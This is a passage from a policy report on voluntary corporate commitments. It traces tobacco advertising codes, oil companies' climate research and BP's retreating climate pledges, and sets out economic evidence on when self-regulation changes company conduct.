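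Tobacco companies also benefited when others made their case. Davis (2008) found in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* that BAT had secretly written two reports that the International Advertising Association published in 1983 and 1986. The reports concluded that banning tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. The Tobacco Institute helped arrange for the marketing professor credited as their editor to present the findings to Congress.

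It is hard to measure how much harm the doubt did. Gallup found that 41% of Americans thought smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer in January 1954, and 92% did in 1999, so the industry eventually lost the argument, but slowly. In a 1970 study for Reynolds, 68% of smokers either agreed that moderate smoking was safe or didn't know. Some of them would have believed this or been unsure without any encouragement, because nicotine is addictive and people tend to be optimistic about their own risks.

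Panzer judged that the strategy had worked in court and "on the political front" but was failing as public relations. That was still a considerable success, because doubt can prevent a law without convincing most people if it gives legislators who would rather not act a respectable reason to wait. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (2026) describes the tobacco companies' method as a playbook that other industries later adopted.

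### The advertising code of 1964

When the Surgeon General's report came out, no statute, ruling or court decision had required a health warning on cigarettes, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*. After the report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, concluded that cigarette advertising was deceptive and that advertisers had a responsibility to warn the public. It planned to require warnings from 1 January 1965.

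The companies announced a Cigarette Advertising Code within a month of the FTC's hearings. EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels* says they wanted to show Congress and the public that the industry wanted to regulate itself and that the FTC was hindering it. Nine companies took part, and Time's *Tobacco* reported that they named Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to run the code.

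The code, which Pontius reprints, had surprisingly strict enforcement provisions. The administrator could not work for a tobacco company or own shares in one, and had "complete and final authority" over whether an advertisement complied. Companies had to submit advertisements for approval before using them, unless the administrator exempted a type. Each violation could cost a company up to $100,000 (roughly a million dollars today), and the administrator could make the violation public.

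The code banned cigarette advertisements in school and college media and in programmes or publications directed "primarily" at people under 21. Models had to be at least 25 and look at least that old. Athletes could not appear as smokers. Advertisements could not present smoking as essential to success or sexual attraction, and health claims needed the administrator's approval.

On paper, this scheme was far stronger than the commitments AI developers made in 2023 and 2024, which gave no outsider the power to block a release or impose a fine. It had a fair chance of controlling the tobacco industry, if any well-designed voluntary scheme could have.

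The code was loosely worded, however. A television programme with millions of teenage viewers did not count as directed primarily at them if most of its audience was adult. An advertisement could use a rugged cowboy to make smoking look attractive without claiming that smoking was essential to being attractive. Only the administrator could act on a breach, so parents and health charities could not enforce the code. It also did not require companies to tell smokers about cancer.

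In 1964, Time magazine speculated that the new cigarette advertising code might end Marlboro's use of "husky and tattooed" men. Two years later, Pontius was still calling for an end to he-men in cigarette advertising and concluded that the code had not changed the main thrust of the ads. Lorillard, one of the nine companies in the code, resigned from it in March 1966.

Pontius wrote too early to judge the code's long-term effect, but Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996), in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, looked back over 32 years and judged it more harshly. They found that companies had regularly violated its main provisions in letter and spirit, while citing it as evidence that they advertised responsibly and needed no further regulation. The companies had quietly dismantled the code's administration and enforcement soon after adopting it, and a 1990 revision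 omitted both.

Meyner could fine companies that broke the code, but the strict enforcement provisions failed because the companies that had created them could also abolish them without penalty.

### The warning label of 1965

The companies also had less need for a strict code once Congress had dealt with the FTC's plan. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which President Johnson signed in July 1965, required every packet from January 1966 to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". According to EBSCO, Congress chose a milder warning than some of the alternatives. The FTC had wanted to warn smokers that cigarettes were dangerous and could cause death from cancer and other diseases.

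This was a binding law rather than a promise, but it gave the industry much of what it had sought from the code. The companies accepted a weak duty to put a warning on packets and gained several years of protection from stronger duties elsewhere. The Act barred the FTC until July 1969 from requiring any health statement in cigarette advertisements. It also preempted, or overrode, state law, so states could not require a health statement in advertisements or any warning on packets beyond the federal one.

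The warning appeared in the same words on every packet, which was more than any of the industry's promises about informing smokers had achieved. In 1970 Congress passed a law that strengthened the wording, attributed the warning to the Surgeon General, and ended cigarette advertising on television and radio. The warning still had a limited effect on what smokers believed. In 1977 Martin Fishbein, a researcher on attitudes, reported to the FTC that almost half of current smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous.

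### Voluntary agreements outside the United States

Britain relied on negotiated agreements for longer. The Royal College of Physicians published a report on smoking in 1962, and *Medicine and the Public* describes a study that reached the Ministry of Health just afterwards. Spending on tobacco advertising had risen by 50% in 1960 alone, and the teenage market was growing. The government banned cigarette commercials from television in 1965, but dealt with most other advertising through agreements with the manufacturers. In 1971, manufacturers began putting a health warning on packets under one of these agreements rather than an Act of Parliament.

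The agreements did less to limit how companies attracted new smokers. *Bringing you the best* quotes 1956 market research for Imperial Tobacco that recommended recruiting people aged roughly 15 to 23 and showing that sports figures smoke. Imperial's subsidiary John Player & Sons began sponsoring cricket in 1969, and the matches put its name back on television four years after the commercials had ended. A company that agrees to give up one form of promotion can spend the money on another that the agreement doesn't cover.

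By 2001 Britain's voluntary agreement on tobacco advertising had lapsed and the government had promised a ban, a health department spokesman told Marketing Week (*Government rebuffs tobacco ad standards*). *Member states need to take action against tobacco advertising* (2001), from the World Health Organization (WHO), lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Finland, Sweden and Thailand among the countries that had already replaced voluntary agreements with legal bans. WHO was campaigning for such bans, but these were different kinds of governments, and all had tried the voluntary approach first.

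*Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s* reports that the Tobacco Institute of India promoted its own code before the Health Ministry introduced a bill in December 1994. A manager at BAT in London steered the drafting, with advice from Reynolds and Rothmans. The institute said it wanted to work with India's advertising standards council, but rejected the council's proposal, which would have banned celebrity testimonials and models holding cigarettes. This suggests that the companies cared more about writing the rules themselves than about having rules.

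Documents from Lebanon show how companies decided what to give up. In 1995 an executive wrote of devising a voluntary code that would clarify "all marketing freedoms not already proscribed" and serve as "a demonstration of responsibility" to the government. When health officials discussed an advertising ban in 2000, the industry planned to list concessions it could offer voluntarily or, if necessary, under threat of a law. The aim, according to papers quoted in *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*, was to "put the matter to bed" for many years. Decades earlier, West German manufacturers were likewise ready to give up television advertising if pressure for a law grew, according to *Inhaling Democracy*.

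### Project Cerberus

Tobacco companies made their largest promise in response to their largest threat. In the late 1990s WHO began work on the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that could commit countries around the world to restrict tobacco advertising. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* quotes an industry document that called the treaty an "unprecedented challenge to the tobacco industry's freedom to continue doing business".

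Between 1999 and 2001, BAT, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco responded with a plan they called Project Cerberus. Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz (2008), quoted in SourceWatch's *Project Cerberus*, describe it as an attempt to build a global voluntary system as an alternative to the treaty. The companies intended to have an independent body audit their compliance and to draw attention to youth smoking prevention. By the time they announced their International Tobacco Products Marketing Standards in September 2001, the plan no longer included the audit body.

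The three companies had more than two-fifths of world tobacco sales, and four smaller ones reportedly joined them. BBC News' *Tobacco firms plan advertising limits* (2001) reported that they would stop advertising on television and radio, marketing directly to young people and hiring celebrities. WHO complained that the standards reopened the debate about television and radio advertising in countries that already found it unacceptable. Both the BBC article and WHO said the limits were weaker than the law in many places, such as Thailand, which already banned all cigarette advertising. But the companies said they would work to have the standards written into law where existing controls were looser.

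WHO also objected to the idea that advertising could reach adults and spare children. An advertisement can't reach 19-year-olds without also reaching 17-year-olds, and one aimed at people of 18 to 24 is especially attractive to younger teenagers who want to seem older. *Fatal Deception*, a report on the standards, concluded that they would bring no substantive change. WHO also quoted financial analysts at Credit Suisse First Boston, who suggested that the companies "could be trying to counter" WHO's proposals for reducing smoking.

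If that was the purpose, it failed. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* reports that the World Health Assembly unanimously adopted the treaty on 21 May 2003, and that 168 signatories followed. The companies kept promoting their standards as an alternative. In 2008, a BBC investigation found BAT breaking its own rules in Malawi, Mauritius and Nigeria, as CorpWatch's *Absolving Your Sins and CYA* recounts. The company was advertising and selling single cigarettes, which children can afford more easily than a packet, and sponsoring branded concerts with no age limit. The standards had no auditor, so it was left to television journalists to discover this.

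### What the companies wanted from their promises

Apart from the Frank Statement, which was mainly a response to falling sales, companies made these promises when they faced the prospect of a particular law, rule or treaty. Taking voluntary action to make a law less likely or weaker is called forestalling, and tobacco companies discussed it openly among themselves. Landman, writing for the website PR Watch, quotes an undated BAT strategy document on how a voluntary code would "enable government to claim that they 'have done something'" when pressure groups demanded action. Such codes are useful to politicians as well as companies, which helps explain why governments kept accepting them.

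In 1991 Joshua Slavitt of Philip Morris wrote a note, reproduced by ASH, about the industry's programme to discourage young people from smoking. His first "ultimate means" of judging the programme was a reduction in laws restricting the companies' sales and marketing, and his second was the passage of laws favourable to the industry. The industry also ran a campaign that urged parents to keep their children from smoking. *Harmful Marketing* reports that the campaign ran in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people, and that the industry used it to reassure politicians that they had no need to regulate.

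A promise made to avoid a law can still be worth something, because a company could avoid the law by behaving so well that nobody needs one. But once legislators lose interest, the company has what it wanted, and it gets little in return for the cost of keeping the promise. The 1964 code fits this pattern well. Enforcement was strict when the threat of legislation was greatest, and there was almost none a few years later.

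The research on tobacco companies' voluntary codes has a bias. In *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014) reviewed 48 articles covering 1990 to 2013, including only those about the industry's efforts to influence marketing rules. Studies chosen this way are good at showing how companies used voluntary codes, but they would mostly miss a code that companies adopted and quietly followed.

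### Promises that changed conduct

At least two voluntary measures did change what tobacco companies did. One was the British packet warning of 1971. The other ended what the American trade called the tar derby, in which brands of the late 1950s competed to advertise the lowest tar and nicotine. The chairman of the FTC and several company presidents agreed to stop it, and the figures largely disappeared from advertisements from 1960.

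Both were easy to verify, since anyone could look at a packet or open a magazine. A company that broke the tar agreement would have alerted every competitor as well as the FTC. The agreement also suited the companies. Advertising about tar reminds people why they might want less of it, as the industry had learned in 1953, so each company benefited when its rivals didn't mention tar and lost little by not mentioning it either.

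The agreement may not have helped smokers. The economist John Calfee, who discussed it in a 1985 working paper for the FTC, thought the regulators had made a serious mistake. In a later essay, he argued that the government, not the industry, had held back safer cigarettes. On this view, competition over tar had given companies a reason to improve the product and smokers a reason to ask for it. The argument looks weaker now, because researchers have since found that people who switch to low-tar cigarettes tend to puff harder or smoke more, which cancels the benefit. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a promise protects the public just because companies keep it.

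In March 1966 the FTC changed its mind and announced that it would allow factual statements of tar and nicotine content. Meyner, who still administered the advertising code, refused to accept the change. This was the most visible stand by the industry's independent watchdog in Pontius's account, and it was an attempt to keep information about cigarettes out of advertisements after the government had decided to allow it. By May American Tobacco was printing the figures on packets of its Carlton brand anyway.

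## What did oil companies know, and what came of their climate pledges?

Unlike the tobacco industry's record, the oil industry's can show how a company behaves once it has admitted the danger of its product. Tobacco companies made most of their promises while denying or doubting that cigarettes cause disease. ExxonMobil also spent years disputing climate science that its own scientists had helped to produce, but BP publicly accepted the risk in 1997 and later promised to produce less oil and gas.

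### The warning of 1968

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association of the US oil industry, paid for one of the early warnings about carbon dioxide. In 1968, Stanford Research Institute scientists Elmer Robinson and Bob Robbins wrote a report for it on air pollutants. According to Inside Climate News' *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar*, they advised that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels deserved as much concern as smog and soot, and called it the only air pollutant proven to be "of global importance to man's environment". They thought a 25% rise in its concentration by 2000 was realistic, and listed melting ice caps and rising seas among the possible consequences. The actual rise from 1968 to 2000 was closer to 15%.

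In 1972 the API mentioned the report's findings on carbon dioxide in a summary of its research. That year the National Petroleum Council, a body of industry representatives that advises the federal government, praised the two scientists' work on ordinary pollutants but relied on an older, more sceptical source for carbon dioxide.

The report was obscure but not exactly secret, since other authors cited it. Mother Jones' *What Big Oil Knew About Its Products' Climate Risks—and When* reports that Carroll Muffett, a lawyer who began researching the industry's early knowledge in 2008, kept seeing it in footnotes before he knew what it contained.

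### How good Exxon's projections were

Exxon went further than the trade association and did its own climate research. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how well that research predicted later warming. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists and found 12 with usable projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. These contained 16 separate temperature projections, 12 of them from models company scientists had built or run.

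They then compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication up to 2019, in two ways. The first compared warming over time. This can make a good model look inaccurate, because a scientist who understands the climate perfectly may still misjudge how much coal and oil people will burn. The second therefore divided the temperature change by the change in radiative forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases cause, and multiplied the result by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This tests whether the model predicted the right amount of warming for a given amount of gas.

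A projection passed if it did not differ significantly from the measurements at the 95% confidence level. The pass rate also depends on whether a graph with high, middle and low scenarios counts as three projections or as one dataset.

| | Passed on warming over time | Passed on warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 projections counted separately | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 datasets | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

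The figure of "63% to 83%" is therefore the share of projections that later measurements confirmed. Bommasani and colleagues misdescribe this slightly in the California report, where they write that Exxon's researchers modelled future warming "with 63%-83% accuracy". This wrongly suggests that the projected temperatures were off by between a sixth and a third. Exxon's average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the average of 18 academic and government projections from roughly the same period was 0.19°C.

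Supran and colleagues separately measured how close each projection came to the observed temperatures, using a skill score. It compares a projection's error with the error of a forecast that temperatures would not change. A perfect projection scores 100%, one no better than "no change" scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. If the world warmed by 1°C and a model had predicted 0.8°C, the score would be about 80%. The company's 16 projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for the academic and government models. The skill score and the pass-or-fail test can give different results, as with a 1982 Exxon projection that scored 82% but narrowly failed the test.

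The pass-or-fail test favors vague forecasts, because a projection with wide error bars can pass more easily. Both of the datasets that failed on warming over time had no error bars. The earliest projection, from 1977, was also poor. It predicted too much warming, and relative to forcing it was less accurate than a forecast of no change.

Supran and Oreskes are not neutral either. Both have supported campaigns urging investors to sell fossil fuel shares and have given expert input in some lawsuits against oil companies. But they took their scoring method from earlier work on academic models, and anyone with the documents can repeat the calculation.

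A more serious objection is that the scores depend on hindsight. An Exxon manager reading the 1982 projection couldn't know that it would prove accurate. But the manager could see how uncertain the company's scientists were. The uncertainty across their projections was ±21%, similar to the ±16% for academic projections, and their range excluded zero human-caused warming.

Much of this research was also public. Five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed papers, and company scientists had produced eleven of their own twelve projections with academics. But outsiders could not see how seriously Exxon took the subject. The company circulated the 1982 projection widely among its managers in an internal briefing marked as proprietary.

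### What the industry told the public

In 1980 the API published a booklet, *Two Energy Futures*, that argued for expanding fossil fuels. About six months earlier a Stanford engineer, John Laurmann, had warned an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt", as Bommasani and colleagues recount. The booklet gave readers the impression that scientists were not very worried, and used the astronomer Carl Sagan as an example, although Sagan had warned that even one or two degrees of warming could be catastrophic. *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* reproduces the passages side by side. The booklet did mention a coal study's remark that some effects of carbon dioxide might become detectable before the end of the century, but only after quoting the study's conclusion that this was no reason to delay expanding coal.

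The industry's best-known group for casting doubt on climate science was the Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal, car and power companies and their trade associations formed in 1989 to oppose mandatory emissions cuts. In a 2009 New York Times article, Andrew Revkin compared the coalition's public material with its internal papers. In the early 1990s, it told legislators and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases was "not well understood". In 1995, its own technical advisers wrote in a draft primer that the basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions on climate, were "well established" and undeniable. They also included a section that reviewed the main contrarian theories and explained why they were unconvincing. The coalition's leaders asked them to remove that section before approving the primer.

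Supran and colleagues quote a 1988 internal memo in which Exxon also planned to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science of the enhanced greenhouse effect. In 1999 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections were based on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, claimed in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million would differ from those at 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied that the higher level would cause about 1.3°C more warming.

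Doubt about human-caused warming was easier to defend in 1980 than later. Exxon's scientists had estimated that the warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, within that range, the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect. ExxonMobil was still disputing this in 2004, claiming that scientific uncertainty limited any objective, quantitative estimate of the human role.

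### Voluntary programmes for power companies

While this argument went on, the US government tried voluntary programmes. The best-studied ones covered electric utilities rather than oil producers. They are still useful here because utilities burned much of the country's coal. Utilities also had to report their fuel use under other rules, so researchers could compare what they promised with what they emitted, which nobody can do with the Frank Statement.

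In the Climate Challenge, which ran from the mid-1990s to 2000, hundreds of utilities signed agreements with the Department of Energy. Each could choose to promise cuts in its total emissions, cuts in its emissions per unit of electricity, or merely particular projects such as planting trees. Utilities that fell short faced no penalty.

Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000), in *Voluntary Behavior by Electric Utilities*, found no sign that utilities which volunteered more also cut their carbon dioxide emissions more. They first modelled which utilities would volunteer, and how much, from their circumstances. A simple comparison of members and non-members would be misleading, because a utility that already plans to close an old coal plant has an easy reason to join.

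*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) compared companies that joined the programme early with those that joined late. Overall, members did not reduce emissions significantly more than non-members. The early joiners did make real reductions, but the late joiners' membership was largely symbolic. The early joiners had been under more political pressure in their states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. Late joiners could free ride, sharing the good reputation that other companies' reductions had earned the programme without making similar reductions themselves.

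A programme can therefore look good in its first years and get worse as it grows. The first companies to sign are also a poor guide to how the rest will behave.

The government's voluntary emissions registry, which Congress created in 1992, let companies report individual projects without reporting their total emissions, and nobody verified the reports. For example, a utility could open a power plant that added a million tonnes of carbon dioxide to its emissions, plant a forest that absorbed 100,000, and report only the 100,000-tonne reduction. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, compared utilities' reports with their actual emissions. They found that participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, and that the emissions of utilities that stayed out fell.

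Kim and Lyon's result is a reason to be wary of companies' disclosures as well as their promises. If companies chose what to enter in the registry, every entry could be true and the overall picture still false.

### BP admits the risk

John Browne, BP's chief executive, broke with the rest of the industry in a speech at Stanford in May 1997. He argued that the time to consider climate policy was when the possibility of a link with greenhouse gases "cannot be discounted", rather than when science had conclusively proved it, and that BP had reached that point. This was nearly the opposite of the tobacco companies' demand for proof. BP left the Global Climate Coalition around this time, and Shell followed in 1998.

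In 1998 Browne promised to cut emissions from BP's own operations to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010. BP set up a scheme for its business units to trade emissions permits, and it reached the target about eight years early. It did so partly because many of the cuts paid for themselves, since the company could sell gas that it would otherwise have leaked or burned off at wells.

BP's 1998 promise covered only emissions from its own operations, but most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil is released when a customer burns it.

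In February 2020, BP announced that it would become a net zero company by 2050, meaning that it would emit no more greenhouse gas than it removed or offset. In August it said it would cut its oil and gas production by at least one million barrels a day, or 40%, from 2019 levels by 2030, according to the announcement in DirectorsTalk's *BP sets out strategy to deliver net zero ambition*. The target excluded BP's stake in the Russian company Rosneft, but it was still extraordinary for a large oil company to plan to sell much less of its main product.

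### How the pledge shrank

BP's *Our net zero ambition and aims* (2025) includes every version of the company's aims, which makes the changes unusually easy to follow. The table combines these aims with BP's output targets.

| Aim for 2030 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas output | At least 1 million barrels a day below 2019 | About 2 million barrels a day | 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day |
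| Emissions from the oil and gas BP produces, compared with 2019 | 35–40% lower | 20–30% lower | No aim |
| Emissions from BP's own operations, compared with 2019 | 30–35% lower | 50% lower | 45–50% lower |

BP strengthened some of its climate pledges in 2022, before its first large retreat in February 2023. It raised its target for cutting emissions from its own operations to 50%, and promised to reduce the net carbon in each unit of energy it sold to zero by 2050, rather than by half. Morningstar noted that BP later scaled back its targets without a shareholder vote, after a period of record profits for the largest oil companies. A 2023 shareholder resolution to tighten BP's 2030 target for customers' emissions, bringing it in line with the Paris climate agreement, got 16.75% of the vote.

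In February 2025 BP dropped its plan to limit output. *BP returns to production growth* (Mainwaring, 2025) gives the limit as 2 million barrels a day. BP also retired its aim for emissions from the oil and gas it produces, including an interim target of a 10–15% cut by the end of 2025. It weakened its 2030 aim for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells from a 15–20% reduction to 8–10%. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, reported that BP also cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year, $5 billion less than before.

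BP also reworded its two remaining aims, which are now conditional on being "enabled by supportive government policies". The main statements of those aims in 2020 and 2023 did not include this condition.

### Why BP changed course

One reason BP has given is that it misjudged the market. Murray Auchincloss, then its chief executive, said in 2025 that demand for oil and gas was stronger than BP would have expected five years earlier and that the transition had been slower (BOE Report, 2025). In 2023 the company had also pointed to the need for secure and affordable energy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

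The other reason is BP's share price. At the 2025 annual meeting, Auchincloss told shareholders that BP recognised "the valuation gap between bp and our peers" and intended to close it, first by growing oil and gas production (BP, 2025). The Guardian reported that BP had lost almost a quarter of its market value in two years, while Shell and ExxonMobil had gained value as they pursued more oil and gas. Elliott Management, a hedge fund known for pressing companies to change course, had also taken a stake in BP.

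BP's first reason has some merit. If customers want the same amount of oil, other producers can replace much of what BP doesn't pump, so the climate benefits much less than the size of BP's cut would suggest. A company that cuts production alone loses money, and the benefit to anyone else is uncertain. But this was just as true in 2020, when BP made its promise knowing that its rivals had not, and it supports a rule that binds every producer rather than reliance on another voluntary pledge.

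The second reason is probably more important. Changes in demand might have justified a slower decline in output, but they explain less well why BP dropped the emissions aim altogether instead of lowering it again. Investors could compare BP with companies that had promised less, and they paid more for those companies' shares.

### BP and Shell in 2026

BP met the climate targets it had retained for 2025. BP's *Getting to net zero* reports a 37% reduction in operational emissions since 2019, against a target of 20%, and a 7% reduction in the carbon intensity of the energy it sells, against a target of 5%. Its methane intensity was 0.04%, below the target of 0.20%.

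BP achieved most of the 37% reduction by selling parts of its business. Its emissions totaled 54.5 million tonnes in 2019, and it attributes a reduction of 18 million tonnes to these sales and 5.7 million to actual emissions cuts, partly offset by growth elsewhere. Without the sales it would have missed its target, since 5.7 million tonnes is only about 10% of the 2019 total. An oil field usually keeps producing under its new owner, so selling one lowers BP's reported emissions but doesn't necessarily lower total emissions. BP's operational emissions rose slightly in 2025 as new projects started up.

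The two surviving aims are also the easier ones to meet while selling more oil. One covers BP's operations, which emitted 34.3 million tonnes in 2025. The other covers energy products it sells, which were responsible for 621 million tonnes over their life cycle. For those products, BP aims only to lower emissions per unit of energy, which it can do by adding electricity to what it sells, even if it sells as much oil as before.

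BP's plans may change again on 15 December, when Meg O'Neill, chief executive since April 2026, is due to present an updated strategy. She inherited the emphasis on oil and gas, and has put BP's North Sea assets and US biogas business up for sale, according to Dow Jones' *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026). In October BP warned of a write-down of up to $4.5 billion following the move away from its green targets, according to Norman's *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn* (2026). The retreat therefore has a cost too, although a write-down mostly recognises money BP has already spent.

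Shell promised less than BP and retreated in a similar way. In March 2024 it abandoned its target of cutting the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 45% by 2035, and weakened its 2030 goal from a 20% cut to 15–20% (Gabbatiss, 2024, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*). Shell cited uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition, but kept its target of net zero by 2050. A company can more easily retain a target 26 years away than one that falls due while its current managers are still in their jobs.

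Shell has since invested further in gas. In October 2026 it announced that it had bought the Canadian producer ARC Resources and would go ahead with the second phase of LNG Canada, a plant that liquefies gas for export (Shell (2026)).

### What admitting the risk changed

BP's admission in 1997 changed some of its conduct. The company stopped funding a coalition that disputed the science, cut waste in its own operations, published targets that outsiders could check, and supported a price on carbon. ExxonMobil did none of this at the time. BP's public commitments made its later retreat much easier to see than if it, like ExxonMobil, had never promised to cut output.

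The admission had far less effect on how much oil and gas BP planned to sell. In February 2026 S&P Global found that the five largest Western oil companies, including BP, Shell and ExxonMobil, all planned significant growth in production. ExxonMobil had spent years casting doubt on climate models and BP had accepted the risk almost three decades earlier, yet both planned to produce more. BP still accepts the risk, but it has dropped the part of its response that would have cost it the most.

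After the admission, BP still had to publish certain information about climate change, and its managers could not end that requirement by themselves. Shareholders had imposed it through resolutions passed in 2015 and 2019 with the board's support. The first resolution covers matters such as how BP manages operational emissions and how well its business would hold up as the world moves away from fossil fuels. The second requires BP to describe how its strategy is consistent with the Paris goals. Both were special resolutions, so they became part of the company's constitution and bind it, as BP acknowledges in a note to shareholders reproduced by PRI, an investors' network.

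In April 2026 the board asked shareholders to revoke both, arguing that mandatory reporting rules had largely superseded them and that they predated BP's net zero ambition. The first argument is reasonable if the new rules cover the same ground, but BP was asking to be released from the duties just as its strategy was becoming harder to reconcile with the goals in question. About 47% of votes were in favour, according to Yahoo Finance's *BP shareholders reject 2 resolutions over climate disclosures*, short of the 75% BP needed. The directors had been able to drop the output and emissions aims on their own, but BP still has to explain to its shareholders how producing more oil and gas fits with the Paris agreement.

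## When do voluntary programmes change what companies do?

Tobacco and oil can't show how often voluntary measures fail. But economists have studied dozens of less famous programmes, mostly for cutting pollution, by comparing companies that joined with similar companies that didn't. They found more failures than successes.

### Why companies volunteer

Some voluntary measures pay for themselves, as many of BP's early emissions cuts did. Others attract customers or investors who care about the environment. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) list these motives in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, along with influencing or delaying regulation and covering up conduct that has drawn bad publicity. All three are economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had almost 40 voluntary programmes at the last count they cite.

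Companies can forestall a law by reducing the harm it would address. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) note that political action takes effort, since people have to learn about a problem, organise and lobby. If companies reduce the harm enough on their own, what the public would still gain from a law may not be worth that effort. Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew.

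Companies may not manage this even when it would pay all of them. Suppose, for example, five companies face a law that has a 50% chance of passing and would cost each of them 100, so each expects to lose 50. They could set up a voluntary programme that costs each member 10, and each company that joins would lower the chance of the law passing by 6 percentage points.

A company that joins alone pays 10 and saves 6, so it doesn't join. If all five joined, the chance of the law would fall by 30 points to 20%. Each company would pay 10 and save 30, leaving it 20 better off. But each would do even better by staying out while the other four joined. It would pay nothing and expect to lose 26 to the law, compared with a total of 30 if it joined them. Like the late joiners of the power companies' Climate Challenge, it would be free riding. Every company can make the same calculation, so none joins.

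A penalty for staying out can solve this. Joining costs a company 4 more than it gets back, so any penalty above 4 makes joining the better choice. The penalty might be a fine, a lost contract or extra attention from inspectors. It has to be larger in an industry with more companies. If fifty companies shared the same 30-point reduction, each would lower the chance of the law by only 0.6 points, and the penalty would have to exceed 9.4.

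The programme also needs the threat of a law. If an election cuts the chance of the law to 5%, each company expects to lose only 5, so the programme would cost more than it saved even if it removed the threat completely. The members would then do best to end it, along with the penalty. American tobacco companies did much the same with their 1964 advertising code.

What suits the companies may not suit the public. Suppose that all five join and that the programme achieves 30% of what the law would. Without the programme, the public had an even chance of the law's full effect, so its expected protection was 50%. With the programme, it has a 20% chance of the full effect and an 80% chance of 30% of it:

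0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 30% = 44%

The public is worse off, although every company kept its promise and the programme did some good. For the public to be no worse off, the programme would have to achieve 37.5% of what the law would.

This comparison is a little unfair to voluntary programmes. It ignores the effort the public saves by not campaigning and assumes that the law would work as intended. It also treats a guaranteed 30% as no better than a gamble with the same average, although a cautious person might well prefer an expected 44% with a guaranteed minimum of 30% to an even chance of getting nothing. But companies know much better than legislators whether their programme will achieve 30% or 40%, and they have an incentive to claim 40%.

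Voluntary programmes do seem to reduce demand for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials, the three groups that might demand environmental rules. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three from seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Answers in an experiment are only a rough guide to what an activist would do in a real campaign, but the finding about full participation matters for the example above. Suppose the first four companies to join each lower the chance of the law by 2 points and the fifth lowers it by 22. A member that left the complete programme would then save 10 and lose 22, so no member would leave. The difficulty is getting every company to join, because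 the early joiners gain almost nothing. A trade association can get around this by making the programme a condition of membership, as the American chemical industry did.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that people who lived far from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Careful companies therefore had reason to worry about careless ones. Nash, who studied such codes, observes that trade associations have acted as regulators only in industries that the public and government distrust.

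Members agreed to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but set no target, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none for this by the time of the first large study.

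Besides free riding, a programme like this can suffer from adverse selection, in which bad performers join to hide among good ones, and moral hazard, in which members adopt the rules on paper but don't do the work (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*).

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox looked for both in data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

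Companies with dirtier facilities than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, but that check relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that members improved no faster than non-members is much stronger than the evidence that they improved more slowly.

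The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. But after 1990, companies outside Responsible Care sped up their reductions, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to non-members. If so, comparing the two groups understates the good the programme did.

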